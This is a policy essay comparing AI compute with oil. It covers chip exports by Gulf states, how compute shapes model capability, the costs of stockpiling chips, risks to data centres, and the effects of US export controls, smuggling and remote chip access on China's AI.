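A state that exported AI compute as others export oil could earn rent, hold back capacity during a shortage, or help a large country that had started late on AI, much as Qatar offered gas to Germany after Russia invaded Ukraine. It could also threaten to change sides in a conflict between the United States and China. But the UAE needs American permission for its chips, whereas Saudi Arabia needs no foreign licence to keep its oil. Washington had approved some chip sales by January 2026 (Soliman, 2026, *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia*). Because chips age, the UAE will need permission again for the next generation, and a state that put too much pressure on its customers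 could lose its chip suppliers.

Leicht therefore thinks the lasting advantage is the ability to get chips running cheaply and quickly when other countries lack the electricity or the political support. Leicht expects the UAE to succeed and thinks Saudi Arabia might, but rules out the EU, Britain, Japan and South Korea because they have expensive energy and more regulation.

Those countries could still have good reasons to buy chips for use at home. They might want to run a few sensitive systems, run all the AI their economies use, train specialised models or train frontier models. Leicht argues that each aim needs a different plan. Sensitive systems need data centres that can resist spies and saboteurs, older chips may be enough for general use, and frontier training needs the newest chips and staff who are hard to hire. Most of the national projects Leicht looked at would have 100,000 to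 500,000 H100-equivalents, but the countries behind them have not clearly chosen among these aims.

The argument is convincing about bargaining power, but it also shows a limit of the comparison with oil. A data centre in Abu Dhabi that rents its chips to an American company runs American models. The UAE gets the rent and some leverage, but the American company keeps the ability to make the next model.

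### The case that compute predicts capability

Compute still matters. IAPS notes that the link between training compute and test scores has held for more than a decade. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the compute behind the most notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010, or more than a billionfold in 15 years. Whitfill and colleagues observe that the length of the tasks AI systems can complete, as measured by METR, has grown exponentially since 2019 along with compute.

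Staff and methods grew alongside compute in these trends, so the comparison of Llama models by Ho and colleagues is better evidence. They estimate the benefit of compute at k = 0.168 on average, which means a tenfold increase in compute adds 0.168 × ln(10) = 0.39 to a model's capability on their scale. Better methods and data add 0.297 a year, so ten times the compute adds as much as about 16 months of these improvements.

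The same formula explains why the ranking of leading labs doesn't follow their chip counts. A threefold advantage in compute is worth only about seven and a half months of improvements in methods and data, which a good research team can make up. A hundredfold advantage is worth more than two and a half years. Compute is therefore a good guide to whether a university or a small country can compete with any of five huge companies, but it doesn't reliably show which of those companies has the best model.

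AI companies' budgets also suggest that compute is valuable. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic's costs totaled $9.7 billion in 2025, with 70% going to compute, including $4.1 billion for research and training and $2.7 billion for serving users. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026) reports that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. A large part of that spending meets customer demand, so it is stronger evidence that compute is valuable than that it makes models smarter.

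After DeepSeek's success, John Villasenor of the Brookings Institution argued that scarcity fosters innovation. IAPS accepts that restrictions pushed some Chinese companies towards efficiency, but replies that having less compute is not an advantage overall. If it were, countries would put tariffs on imported chips rather than negotiate for them, and companies would sell their chips rather than buy as many as they can. Universities, which have little compute, would also produce a growing share of new algorithms, but they matter less than they used to. IAPS also expects that as agents improve, countries will be able to use compute to do many kinds of intellectual work. The number of chips a country has would then limit how much of that work it could get done.

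### National shares and national rankings

The United States has acquired 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022, and China about 10%, including chips it makes itself, according to Epoch AI's data from October 2026. The American share of new compute was higher in the first half of 2026, at 78%.

The gap in models is much narrower. TIME, citing Epoch AI's data, reports that Chinese models have lagged American ones by seven months on average. According to Pantheon Insights, the best American model scored only 2.7 percentage points higher than the best Chinese one on the main tests in March 2026. Stanford's researchers concluded that China had nearly erased the American lead. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* still finds a clear American lead across a wide range of tests, with the best Chinese models several months or more behind. The lag in months is the more useful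 measure because scores bunch together when models get most of a test's questions right.

It is tempting to conclude that a sevenfold advantage in chips buys very little. But a lag of a few months is roughly what to expect if compute matters as much as Ho and colleagues estimate. Suppose two countries have equally good methods and one has R times the training compute of the other. If the leader's training compute grows g-fold a year and its methods and data add m a year, then:

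lag in years = k × ln(R) / (k × ln(g) + m)

With R = 7.2, k = 0.168, fivefold growth and m = 0.297, the lag is 0.58 years, or seven months. The close match with the observed lag is partly luck. Estimates of k vary widely, the ratio of training compute between the leading models may differ from the ratio of national totals, and Chinese developers can learn from American models' outputs. But the calculation shows that a large gap in chips can coexist with a small gap in models even if chips are important.

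The gap in AI revenue is closer to the gap in chips. China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. A shortage of chips for serving customers could contribute to this difference, although Chinese companies also charge much less and give many models away.

The strength of a country's AI also depends on how it distributes its chips. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* argues that the compute concentrated in a single project matters more than the national total, and that the United States and China both spread theirs over many companies. It estimates that Google had about 15% of the world's advanced compute, OpenAI 5–10% and DeepSeek barely 1%. China could narrow the gap without new chips by combining most of its compute in one national project, but its companies would have to give up chips they need to serve their own customers.

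The national totals are uncertain, especially for China. Wu Hequan of the Chinese Academy of Engineering puts China at 21% of global computing capacity and the United States at 46% (Li, 2026, *China’s share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030*). That ratio would imply that China lags by less than three months, but it covers all computing capacity, not only AI chips. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its figures for China as lower bounds because information is so limited. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, and at the upper end they would make up most of the country's AI compute. Chinese companies also rent chips in other countries over the internet, and those chips count towards the totals of the countries where they are located.

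## Whether a country can stockpile compute

An oil reserve lets a country keep using oil for a while after its imports stop. The United States created its Strategic Petroleum Reserve in 1975, after the Arab oil embargo. Its salt caverns have an authorised capacity of 714 million barrels, according to Energy Factbook's *U.S. Strategic Petroleum Reserve* (2026). Filling them took more than 30 years, and for most of that time the government drew little oil from them. It sold about 17 million barrels during the 1991 Gulf War and 11 million after Hurricane Katrina in 2005.

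The International Energy Agency (IEA) requires each member country to hold oil stocks equal to at least 90 days of its net imports, though net exporters such as Canada and Norway are exempt. A country with net imports of a million barrels a day therefore needs at least 90 million barrels. According to the IEA's *Oil security and emergency response*, a government can own the oil itself, set up an agency to hold it, or require companies to hold it, and some of the oil can be stored in another country.

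When supply is disrupted, the IEA estimates how much oil the world has lost and how much of it commercial stocks and spare production could replace. If its members agree to release oil, each contributes in proportion to its oil consumption. They have released oil together six times since 1974. The IEA intends releases for short disruptions and doesn't use them to manage prices.

### What the reserves achieved in 2026

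The war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, was the hardest test these reserves have faced. Shipments of crude and refined products through the Strait of Hormuz fell from 21.6 million to 4.9 million barrels a day, according to EIA's *Global Energy Security Data* (2026). Crude shipments alone fell from 15.9 million to 3.7 million.

On 11 March the IEA's members agreed to release 400 million barrels of oil, their largest release ever. That is about 26 days of the crude that normally passes through the strait, according to Enerdata's *IEA member countries agree to release 400 mbl from oil stocks*. The United States promised 172 million barrels and Japan 80 million. But the oil took months to reach buyers. By mid-May, members had released about 164 million barrels, according to Daily Sabah's *Countries tapping into oil stocks at record pace*. The IEA's *How global oil supplies have readjusted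 to help fill the huge gap* (2026) puts the rate in May at 2.5 million barrels a day, which is about 15% of the flow lost through the strait.

Other changes did more than the IEA release. China, which had spent months filling its tanks, cut its crude imports by 4.6 million barrels a day between February and May, almost twice what the release was supplying. Saudi Arabia raised exports from its Red Sea port of Yanbu from 2 million barrels a day to more than 5 million. World demand in the second quarter was also almost 5 million barrels a day lower than a year earlier. Even with the release under way, crude reached a record $144 a barrel in early April. The reserves gave countries time and spared consumers deeper cuts, but they couldn't make up for the loss of shipments through the strait.

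Oil stocks also ran down. The strait closed again in July, and by the end of that month the world's observed stocks had fallen by 410 million barrels since the war began, according to the IEA's *Oil Market Report* (2026) for August. In June, government releases made up 44 million of the 62 million barrels drawn from storage in the OECD's richer economies, according to the *Oil Market Report* (2026) for July.

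The American reserve held 413 million barrels when the war started. By the end of October it had fallen to 282.2 million, the lowest since 1982, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Oil stocks in U.S. strategic petroleum reserve lowest since 1982* (2026). By 27 November it had fallen to 270.5 million, or 38% of its capacity, according to Raw Story's *Trump drains emergency stockpile as experts shoot down his 'for nothing' fix* (2026). World supply had overtaken demand again by then. Xinhua's *Global oil market expected to return to surplus in Q4* (2026) reports that stocks rose by 52 million barrels in October as Gulf exports recovered.

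### A 90-day rule for chips

A chip reserve can't be measured in days of use, because chips already in the country keep working when imports stop. An import ban stops growth, so the equivalent of a 90-day oil reserve would be enough unused chips to keep growing for 90 days. If a country's capacity normally grows g-fold a year, it needs:

reserve = installed base × (g^t − 1)

Here t is the length of the ban in years. Epoch AI estimated a tripling for 2025, so g = 3. For a ban of ninety days, or 0.247 years, the country would need a reserve of unused chips equal to 31% of its installed base (3^0.247 − 1 = 0.31). For a full year, the reserve would have to be twice the installed base.

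Growth may be slowing. In newer data from Epoch AI, quarterly additions of compute have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from sixfold in 2023. At 2.5-fold annual growth, the 90-day reserve is still 25% of the installed base.

Actual plans to stockpile compute are tiny. In February 2025, *South Korea wants to stockpile 10,000 GPUs* (Lim, 2025) described a South Korean plan as a reserve of computer chips. If the GPUs were H100s, they would have made up about 0.05% of the world's AI compute by the end of that year. South Korea also wanted to run them in a national computing centre rather than store them.

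### What it costs to leave chips in a warehouse

Suppose a government buys 200,000 H100s, which is 1% of the 20 million H100-equivalents that chipmakers had sold by the end of 2025, and puts them in a warehouse. After t years, the reserve's share of world capacity is:

share = 1% / g^t

The table shows how much of its original share the reserve keeps. The last two columns use the earlier example of a chip that costs $40,300 and rents for $2.40 an hour at first, with the rent falling 30% each year and interest at 10%.

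| Years in storage | Share kept, g = 3 | Share kept, g = 2.5 | Value of one chip | Cost of not running it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 40% | $26,300 | $18,000 |
| 3 | 3.7% | 6.4% | $10,200 | $43,400 |
| 5 | 0.4% | 1.0% | $3,000 | $61,900 |

Leaving the chip idle for three years forgoes what it would have earned after paying for electricity, plus 10% annual interest on those earnings. The total is 18,000 × 1.1² + 12,240 × 1.1 + 8,210, or about $43,500, which is more than the chip cost. If oil stays at $70 a barrel, holding a barrel for three years costs $23 in interest at the same rate, a third of its price, plus the cost of storage.

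By storing all 200,000 chips for three years, the government would lose $8.7 billion in earnings but have chips with no wear. If 9% of running chips failed each year, which is probably too high, about a quarter of the fleet, or 50,000 chips, would be gone after three years. Those chips would by then be worth about $0.5 billion. Even with these failures, the fleet would have earned about $7.8 billion.

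A long shortage would make storage more expensive. If the rent stayed at $2.40 an hour for three years, an old chip would keep more of its value, but the lost earnings would rise from $43,400 to $59,600. The 600,000 H200s reported to be in storage in Hong Kong could have earned about $39 million a day if they had been installed and fully rented at $2.74 an hour, the price of completed H100 rentals in mid-October.

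A government could keep its 1% share by buying more chips every year. With g = 3, it would need another 400,000 H100-equivalents in the first year and 1.2 million in the second. If the price of computing fell by 23% a year, those purchases would cost $12.4 billion and $28.7 billion. A government needs to add to an oil reserve only when the country's imports grow or it has used some of the oil.

Boxed chips would also be slow to deploy in an emergency. Installation takes three to six months, and 200,000 H100s need about 250 megawatts of power, not counting cooling. The government could have them working within days only if it kept a finished data centre empty, and it would do better to install the chips there and use them.

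Share of world capacity matters much less to a government that only wants to keep a few essential services running than to one that wants to compete in AI. By the earlier estimate, 1,000 H100s can run about 27,000 agents on a model like DeepSeek-V3. They could still do so after three years in storage, and better algorithms might let them do more. But the chips already running those services could keep running them, with some spares for repairs.

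### What Chinese companies bought ahead of controls

Chinese companies have been stockpiling against American controls since at least 2019. Huawei ended that year with inventories worth about 167 billion yuan, 73% more than a year before. In September 2020, American rules cut it off from TSMC, which had made the processors for its phones. The research firm Counterpoint found that Huawei's own processors had disappeared from smartphone shipments by the third quarter of 2022. So the stock lasted about two years, and it ran down much as oil would, because every phone sold used up a processor. Huawei's revenue fell by 29% in 2021, partly because it had sold its Honor phone brand.

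Buyers of AI chips have mostly used them rather than storing them. High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind DeepSeek, had a cluster of about 10,000 A100s before the United States restricted exports of that chip in October 2022. Using the cluster gave its engineers experience that they could not easily have gained later.

In August 2023 the Financial Times reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered about 100,000 Nvidia A800 chips, worth $1 billion, for delivery that year, and another $4 billion of chips for 2024. The US restricted exports of the A800 that October, which put the 2024 deliveries in doubt. Tencent, however, said in November that it had enough chips to develop its Hunyuan model for at least a couple more generations.

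Huawei's stock of high-bandwidth memory is the largest known case. SemiAnalysis estimated that the company had collected 13 million stacks, mainly from Samsung, before the United States restricted sales of this memory to China in December 2024. SemiAnalysis also estimated that Huawei had obtained 2.9 million processor dies from TSMC through another company. Huawei's Ascend 910C, an AI chip, uses two dies and eight memory stacks, so the memory was enough for about 1.6 million chips.

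The hold-out formula for oil works well for this stock, because assembling a chip uses up its components. If Huawei made 800,000 chips a year, it would need 6.4 million stacks a year and run out in about two years. If Chinese suppliers provided 2 million stacks a year, the stock would last almost three:

13 / (6.4 − 2) ≈ 3 years

In other words, Huawei bought itself a few years of production and gave Chinese memory makers time to improve.

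Chinese chipmakers also bought manufacturing tools. The industry association SEMI put China's spending on chipmaking equipment at $49.6 billion in 2024, 35% more than in 2023. Companies would have bought many of these machines anyway, so how much of the total was stockpiling is unknown. But the tools have already proved useful. In 2023 the Chinese manufacturer SMIC used ASML's older deep ultraviolet machines to make an advanced processor for a new Huawei phone, because it couldn't buy extreme ultraviolet machines.

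### Supplies that keep their value better

Chipmaking tools last far longer than the chips they make. ASML says that about 95% of the lithography machines it has sold in the past 30 years are still in use. An idle tool wastes production just as an idle chip wastes computing time, so the owner should run the tool and store spare parts for it. Spare parts cost little to keep, and a missing one can halt a machine worth tens of millions of dollars.

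Some of the raw materials used to make chips keep much longer than others. Gallium metal will be as useful in ten years as it is today, but photoresist, the light-sensitive liquid that factories use to print patterns on wafers, usually expires within months. Helium, which cools wafers during manufacturing, slowly boils off when stored as a liquid. Qatar normally supplies around a third of the world's helium as a by-product of natural gas. The EIA figures show that liquefied natural gas shipments through Hormuz fell from 10.5 billion cubic feet a day at the end of 2025 to 0.8 billion in the second quarter of 2026, so a chipmaker that relied on Qatari helium needed another supplier as well as storage.

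Stockpiled memory keeps its value only if the buyer keeps making chips that can use it. Stockpiling therefore suits Huawei, because export controls limit how quickly it can move to newer designs. It would work poorly for Nvidia, which switches to newer memory every generation or two.

Ordinary chips are often easier to stockpile than AI chips. Roughly two-thirds of today's chips use manufacturing technology from before 2005, according to the interview with Kumar. An aircraft maker can't easily switch to a newer chip because it would have to redesign the equipment and get it recertified, and some newer chips cope less well with harsh conditions. Kumar expects TSMC and Samsung to leave the older-chip business within two or three years, which gives users a reason to stock up now.

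Newkirk (2025), in *An “Open Foundational” Chip Design Standard and Buyers’ Group*, suggests that companies agree on an open design and buy chips together to create a Strategic Microelectronics Reserve. A shared design would make chips from different factories more interchangeable, like barrels of the same grade of oil, so one reserve could more easily serve many users. This wouldn't work for AI chips unless their designs changed more slowly.

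Power capacity is probably the best thing to hold in reserve for AI, because a site with a grid connection can take the newest chips when its owner needs them. If chips become 40% more energy-efficient each year, the same number of megawatts can support 2.7 times as much computing after three years and 5.4 times as much after five. If the world's total computing tripled every year, the site's potential share would still fall to about 10% of its original level after three years, compared with 3.7% for stored chips.

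But a power site helps only if its owner can get chips. CNAS quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, saying that the bottleneck "goes back and forth" between power and chips. A government can't be sure which will be scarce in a crisis.

### Reserving access to running data centres

A government could instead pay chip owners for the right to take over their chips in an emergency. In normal times, the owners would rent the chips to other customers at a discount in exchange for agreeing to give them up at short notice. Cloud companies already sell spare capacity on these terms.

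If customers wanted 30% off a rent of $2.40 an hour, the government would have to cover 72 cents an hour, or about $5,800 a year for a chip used for 8,000 hours. That is a third of what an idle chip costs in its first year. The 30% is a guess, and customers might want a bigger discount if they thought an emergency was likely. The contract could also reserve 1% of a provider's total capacity rather than specific chips, so the reserve would grow and improve with the provider's fleet.

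NSTC's *National Strategic Computing Reserve* (2021) is a federal plan for a reserve of scientific computing that the United States government could call on in a national crisis. NITRD's *National Strategic Computing Reserve* (2021) explains that the plan grew out of the COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium, which in 2020 gave researchers time on supercomputers belonging to laboratories, universities and companies. The plan mainly covers the organisation needed to bring computers in different sectors into use quickly.

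In a 2026 letter, OpenAI proposed that the US government buy "strategic compute" to "secure access today to the compute that it will need tomorrow". OpenAI compared this to the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, while accepting that the two differ. It cited a report that the White House had approved $9 billion in May to help spy agencies catch up on AI, and argued that one-off funding won't be enough. OpenAI sells AI to governments and would probably gain from such a programme, but assured access to compute is still a better design than a stockpile of hardware.

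A government that relies on a provider's chips instead of its own could lose access to them, because the provider might refuse to hand over the capacity or several governments might have claims on the same data centre. In the US, the Defense Production Act lets the government require companies to put its defence orders first. A small country that rents all its computing from abroad has no such power over its providers, so it would need some chips on its own territory for essential services. The contract or law that secures computing time would also have to cover access to a model, since the time is of little use without one to run.

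### If Taiwan stopped making chips

All of this assumes the world keeps making more chips. A Chinese blockade or invasion of Taiwan could stop most of that production, because most of TSMC's factories are on the island. TSMC's Arizona factories might keep running, but they couldn't replace the lost output.

With almost no new supply, g would fall from about 3 to little more than 1, and stored chips would go out of date more slowly. A reserve bought six months before the crisis would keep about 58% of its original share of world capacity, and one bought two years before would keep 11%. Rents would probably rise far above their 2026 level. A government with 200,000 stored chips could add to its computing capacity when hardly anyone else could.

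This is the best argument for a stockpile. It is a good reason to have more chips in the country but a much weaker reason to leave them unused, because chips in use would also still be there during a blockade. A government that had rented out its 200,000 chips for two years could take most of them back when the crisis began, after earning up to $6.4 billion in rent.

Stored chips have an advantage in a crisis because nobody has to stop using them. But if the chance of a crisis is 5% a year and storing a chip costs $18,000 a year, storage pays only if a stored chip would be worth $360,000 more in the crisis than one that was already running, or nine times what the chip cost. Even if the chance were 20% a year, the stored chip would have to be worth $90,000 more.

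Spare chips are easier to justify. At a failure rate of 9% a year, a country with a million chips and no new supply would lose about 90,000 in the first year and 172,000 over two years. Data centres could keep a few months' worth of spares, install the oldest first and buy new ones to replace those they use.

While chip factories are at full capacity, a government that stockpiles chips mostly reduces the number in use elsewhere, possibly in its own country.

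### Data centres as targets

Oil in a salt cavern is hard to destroy, but a data centre is a large building that can be stopped by damage to its power, cooling or network connections. In the first days of the war with Iran, drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby strike damaged another in Bahrain. Amazon reported structural damage, loss of power and water damage from firefighting, and advised customers to move their work to other regions.

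These were general cloud facilities, but an attack on a large AI cluster would destroy hardware that is much harder to replace. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that data centres may increasingly become targets for adversaries who want to harm their rivals. The risk is serious because AI compute is concentrated. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covers 86 sites that together have an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute.

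An attacker can disrupt access to a data centre by cutting the undersea cables that connect it to customers. In 2024 four cables in the Red Sea were cut, by attack or accident, disrupting about a quarter of internet traffic between Asia, Europe and the Middle East, according to CSIS. Yemen's Houthis denied responsibility. After such a cut, customers in Europe could have trouble reaching a Gulf data centre that was working normally.

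A country might keep its compute reserve abroad. IEA members can count oil stored in another country toward their required reserves if the two governments agree on access. CSIS describes a similar idea for computing, in which Saudi Arabia and the UAE would host "digital embassies" where foreign governments keep control of their data under their own laws. Such an agreement could settle who has legal control, but it couldn't protect the data center or its cables.

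Spreading chips over several sites makes a single attack less damaging. It slows the training of large models but suits a reserve meant for running them. A government can also cheaply keep copies of its models in several places. If it lost a data centre, it could then restart its most important services elsewhere, but would have to wait for new chips to replace the lost capacity. Spare chips kept at another site would shorten that wait.

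## What export controls on chips can and cannot do

A reserve protects a country against a supplier that stops selling. For Chinese AI companies, that supplier is the United States, which began requiring licences for exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. As in an oil embargo, a government is using its power over the supply to restrict sales to a rival. But chips, unlike oil, are not consumed when they are used, so a country cut off from them has to worry less about running out than about falling behind its rivals.

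### Two oil embargoes

In July 1941, after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, the United States froze Japan's assets. By August, American oil, which had been about four-fifths of Japan's supply, had stopped arriving. Britain and the Dutch East Indies also stopped selling. Osami Nagano, the head of Japan's naval staff, told Emperor Hirohito that the country's oil stocks would last two years, or eighteen months in a war. Every month of negotiation used up fuel that the navy would need if the talks failed, which gave Japan a reason to attack early. Japan went to war in December and soon captured the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies, but American submarines sank many of the tankers. By 1945, large Japanese warships were staying in port for lack of fuel.

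In October 1973, Arab oil producers stopped selling to the United States and the Netherlands because of their support for Israel in that month's war. The producers also cut total output. The two embargoed countries could still buy oil elsewhere, because oil companies sent them non-Arab oil and sent more Arab oil to everyone else. As a result, they ran short by about as much as other importers did. Most of the harm came from the cut in output, as crude rose from about $3 a barrel to nearly $12 for all importers.

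A government that controls chips can be more selective, at least during a shortage. Makers of advanced chips could sell almost everything they produced in 2026, so the chips kept out of China mostly went to other buyers. Nobody had to cut production, and the exporters lost less money than they would have in a slump.

Both oil embargoes were meant to force a change of policy, in Japan's case to make it withdraw from the territory it had occupied. The chip controls are mainly meant to keep China's AI weaker than America's. A measure that takes years to work is a poor way to force a concession, but it can still hold a rival back. Its slowness also gives the target less reason to start a war before its stocks run out.

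### What a cut-off does to a stock of chips

Take two countries with equal numbers of chips and equally good algorithms. One of them, the target, loses all access to new chips. Each year, 15% of its chips break or become too expensive to run, a harsher assumption than the 9% failure rate used earlier. The rival's stock doubles every year. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of a each year, then after t years:

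target's chips, compared with its own at the start = 0.85^t

target's chips, compared with the rival's = (0.85 / 2)^t

target's effective compute, compared with its own at the start = (0.85 × a)^t

| Years after cut-off | Target's chips (start = 100%) | Share of rival's chips | Target's effective compute, a = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 43% | 2.6 times the start |
| 2 | 72% | 18% | 6.5 times |
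| 3 | 61% | 8% | 17 times |
| 5 | 44% | 1.4% | 108 times |

After three years, the target has lost more than a third of its chips and has only 8% as many as its rival. Yet it can train a model that, at the start, would have needed about 17 times the compute it had then.

The target's effective compute grows as long as algorithmic progress multiplies it by more than 1.18 a year, enough to offset losing 15% of the chips each year. Even at 1.57, the slowest estimate given earlier, effective compute would be 2.4 times its starting level after three years.

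But the 17-fold gain depends on the target learning new methods as fast as its rival. That is plausible while researchers publish their methods and companies release their models, but less plausible if leading labs keep more of their work secret. The target would also have less compute for its own experiments, and some of the most valuable methods work best in large training runs. So 17 is closer to the top of the likely range than to the middle.

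The rival also gets the better algorithms, and its effective compute grows sixfold a year (2 × 3). It reaches the target's three-year level after about 19 months, which puts the target 17 months behind. If algorithms improve sixfold a year instead of threefold, the target is only about a year behind, because chips account for a smaller part of everyone's progress.

Controls therefore affect relative capability much more than absolute capability. Suppose a dangerous ability, such as breaking into well-defended computer networks, requires ten times the effective compute the target has today. The target would get there in about 15 months if its chip stock doubled every year, and in about two and a half years under a complete cut-off. Withholding chips can't permanently stop a rival from having such a model, but it gives a government an extra year to prepare its defences.

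A chip shortage limits how much AI a country can run more than it limits how good the country's best model is. If two countries run the same model and one has 8% as many chips as the other, it can run 8% as many agents.

### Adding the chips that still arrive

No real cut-off is complete. The target can make chips, buy some under licence and smuggle others:

chips next year = 0.85 × chips now + domestic output + licensed imports + smuggled chips

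The next table again starts from parity. In the second row, the three sources together bring in 45% of the original stock every year. In the third, they bring in 45% in the first year, and the amount doubles each year after that.

| New supply | Target's chips after three years (start = 1) | Share of rival's chips |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.61 | 8% |
| 0.45 a year | 1.77 | 22% |
| 0.45, then doubling each year | 3.50 | 44% |

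A steady leak almost triples the target's chip stock as a share of the rival's, but that share still falls every year. To keep up, the target's supply has to grow as fast as the rival's. Each year it would need new chips equal to 115% of its current stock (100% to double the stock and 15% to replace losses).

### Licensed sales

American policy on what Nvidia may sell to China has changed repeatedly. In January 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, agreed to consider applications case by case for sales of the H200, an improved H100 with more memory. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) capped sales to China at 50% of shipments to the United States. The chips travelled through the United States so that the government could collect a 25% tariff on them, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia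 halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

China then restricted the imports itself. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the first H200s reached ByteDance and Tencent in August. The United States was thought to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside the mainland. Japan would hardly have refused oil in 1941, but China could refuse chips because its data centres kept running without them. It also had reason to, because every Nvidia chip that a Chinese company buys is a lost sale for a Chinese chipmaker.

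In the quarter that ended on 25 October, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed products from the Hopper generation, which includes the H200, but it then stopped shipping them (Ya Libnan, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026, a reprint of a Reuters report). Colette Kress, then acting chief executive, didn't explain why or say whether the halt was permanent. Nvidia also left Chinese data centre sales out of its next forecast (Betz, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*, 2026).

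$2.4 billion buys 80,000 H200s at an assumed price of $30,000 each. If China had about a tenth of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, those chips equal 4% of its stock. A full year of sales at this rate would have added 16%, enough to offset the 15% annual loss in the model. The 600,000 H200s reported to be in storage in Hong Kong would have cost $18 billion at the same price. That total is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's figure unless the company sold most of the chips in earlier quarters or they came through other channels.

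### Smuggling

Nobody counts smuggled chips, so estimates vary widely. In 2025, CNAS estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand were smuggled into China during 2024, with a median of 140,000. Epoch AI estimates that a total of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, or between about 15% and 80% of the country's AI compute.

Prosecutors have uncovered only a little of this trade. In December 2025 the US Justice Department broke up a network that had moved more than $160 million of Nvidia chips to China, according to Centre Law Group's *BIS Opens Door for Nvidia H200 & AMD MI325X Exports to China*. At $30,000 each, that is about 5,000 chips, less than 2% of Epoch AI's lowest figure.

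A single large buyer could matter more than dozens of small smugglers. US officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, of passing Nvidia chips to China. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia and says some of the chips may have gone to China. At the assumed price of $30,000 each, $12 billion would buy 400,000 chips. If even a quarter of those went to China, Megaspeed's route carried as many chips as 20 networks like those the Justice Department broke up.

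Newer hardware has also reached China. A rack of Nvidia's GB300 chips, which the United States does not sell to China, turned up in Shanghai in November 2026. The manufacturer, Gigabyte, said it had shipped the rack to Malaysia under licence as a sample in late 2025, according to Voltgrid News' *Gigabyte Calls Shanghai GB300 NVL72 Rack a Licensed 2025 Malaysia Sample* (2026). How it then reached China is unconfirmed. The rack's 72 chips add little to China's total, but engineers can learn from examining them.

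Nvidia plans to make cloud companies outside the United States verify where their chips are. Its tracking tool covers 100,000 GPUs, and researchers at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimate that such checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is accurate enough to detect that a chip has moved from Malaysia to Shanghai, but it wouldn't reveal that a customer in Shanghai is remotely using a chip in Malaysia.

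### Chinese-made chips

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips. Its Ascend 910C has roughly 80% of the peak speed of Nvidia's H100 and about a third of that of the newer B200. Huawei compensates by using more chips. In 2025 SemiAnalysis compared a Huawei system of 384 linked Ascend chips with Nvidia's 72-chip GB200 rack. The Huawei system did well over 1.5 times as much computing but used almost four times as much power. Extra power is a smaller problem in China than in countries where data centres wait years for a grid connection.

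CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* finds that when American officials wrote the first controls, they underestimated how far developers could get with large numbers of weaker chips. The controls also relied too much on limiting the speed of the links between chips, because manufacturers could understate that speed or make it adjustable after the sale.

How many AI chips China can make is harder to establish than how good they are. Jeffrey Kessler, who headed BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, though he had a reason to present the controls as effective. SemiAnalysis thinks Huawei got 2.9 million processor dies from TSMC in Taiwan, enough for about 1.45 million 910Cs. Those dies are evidence of a leak in the controls, but they don't show how many chips China can manufacture on its own.

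China's own factories have to make advanced chips without ASML's best machines, which limits both output and quality. Huawei announced that its Ascend 950 chip, due in 2026, would perform about 10^15 operations per second at a low precision suited to AI. Nvidia's H100, from 2022, performs twice as many. In December 2025, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations estimated that Huawei was producing about 5% as much AI computing power as Nvidia. He forecast that this figure would fall to 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027 because Nvidia was growing faster.

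By August 2026, however, Chinese chips had taken over much of the home market, according to James. Both findings can be true, because a company that makes a few per cent of what Nvidia makes can dominate a market that Nvidia can barely enter. The strength of China's AI depends more on the total amount of computing than on who supplies it, and that total has so far grown more slowly than it would have with free access to Nvidia's chips.

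### How much of the gap between models comes from the controls

Chinese models trail American ones by about seven months on average, but nobody can observe how large the gap would be without export controls. Critics take the small gap as proof that the controls have failed, while supporters say that without them there might be no gap at all.

The formula that predicted a seven-month lag from a 7.2-fold difference in compute can also give a rough guess of how much of that lag is due to export controls. If China would have three times as much compute without the controls, the difference would fall to 2.4-fold and the predicted lag to about three months, so the controls would account for roughly four of the seven months. The tripling is an assumption, and the result also depends on an uncertain estimate of how much compute improves a model.

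Chinese developers say the controls hurt. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem, but the ban on advanced chips was. Distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers, also helps Chinese models stay close to American ones. It needs so few chips that chip controls do little to stop it. If distillation explains much of how Chinese models have caught up, the controls could be limiting China's own research more than the seven-month gap suggests.

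### Using a chip without importing it

A country that buys oil has to take delivery of it, but a company in Shanghai can use a chip in Malaysia by sending data over the internet and getting the finished model back. The chip never crosses the Chinese border, so customs officers have nothing to inspect.

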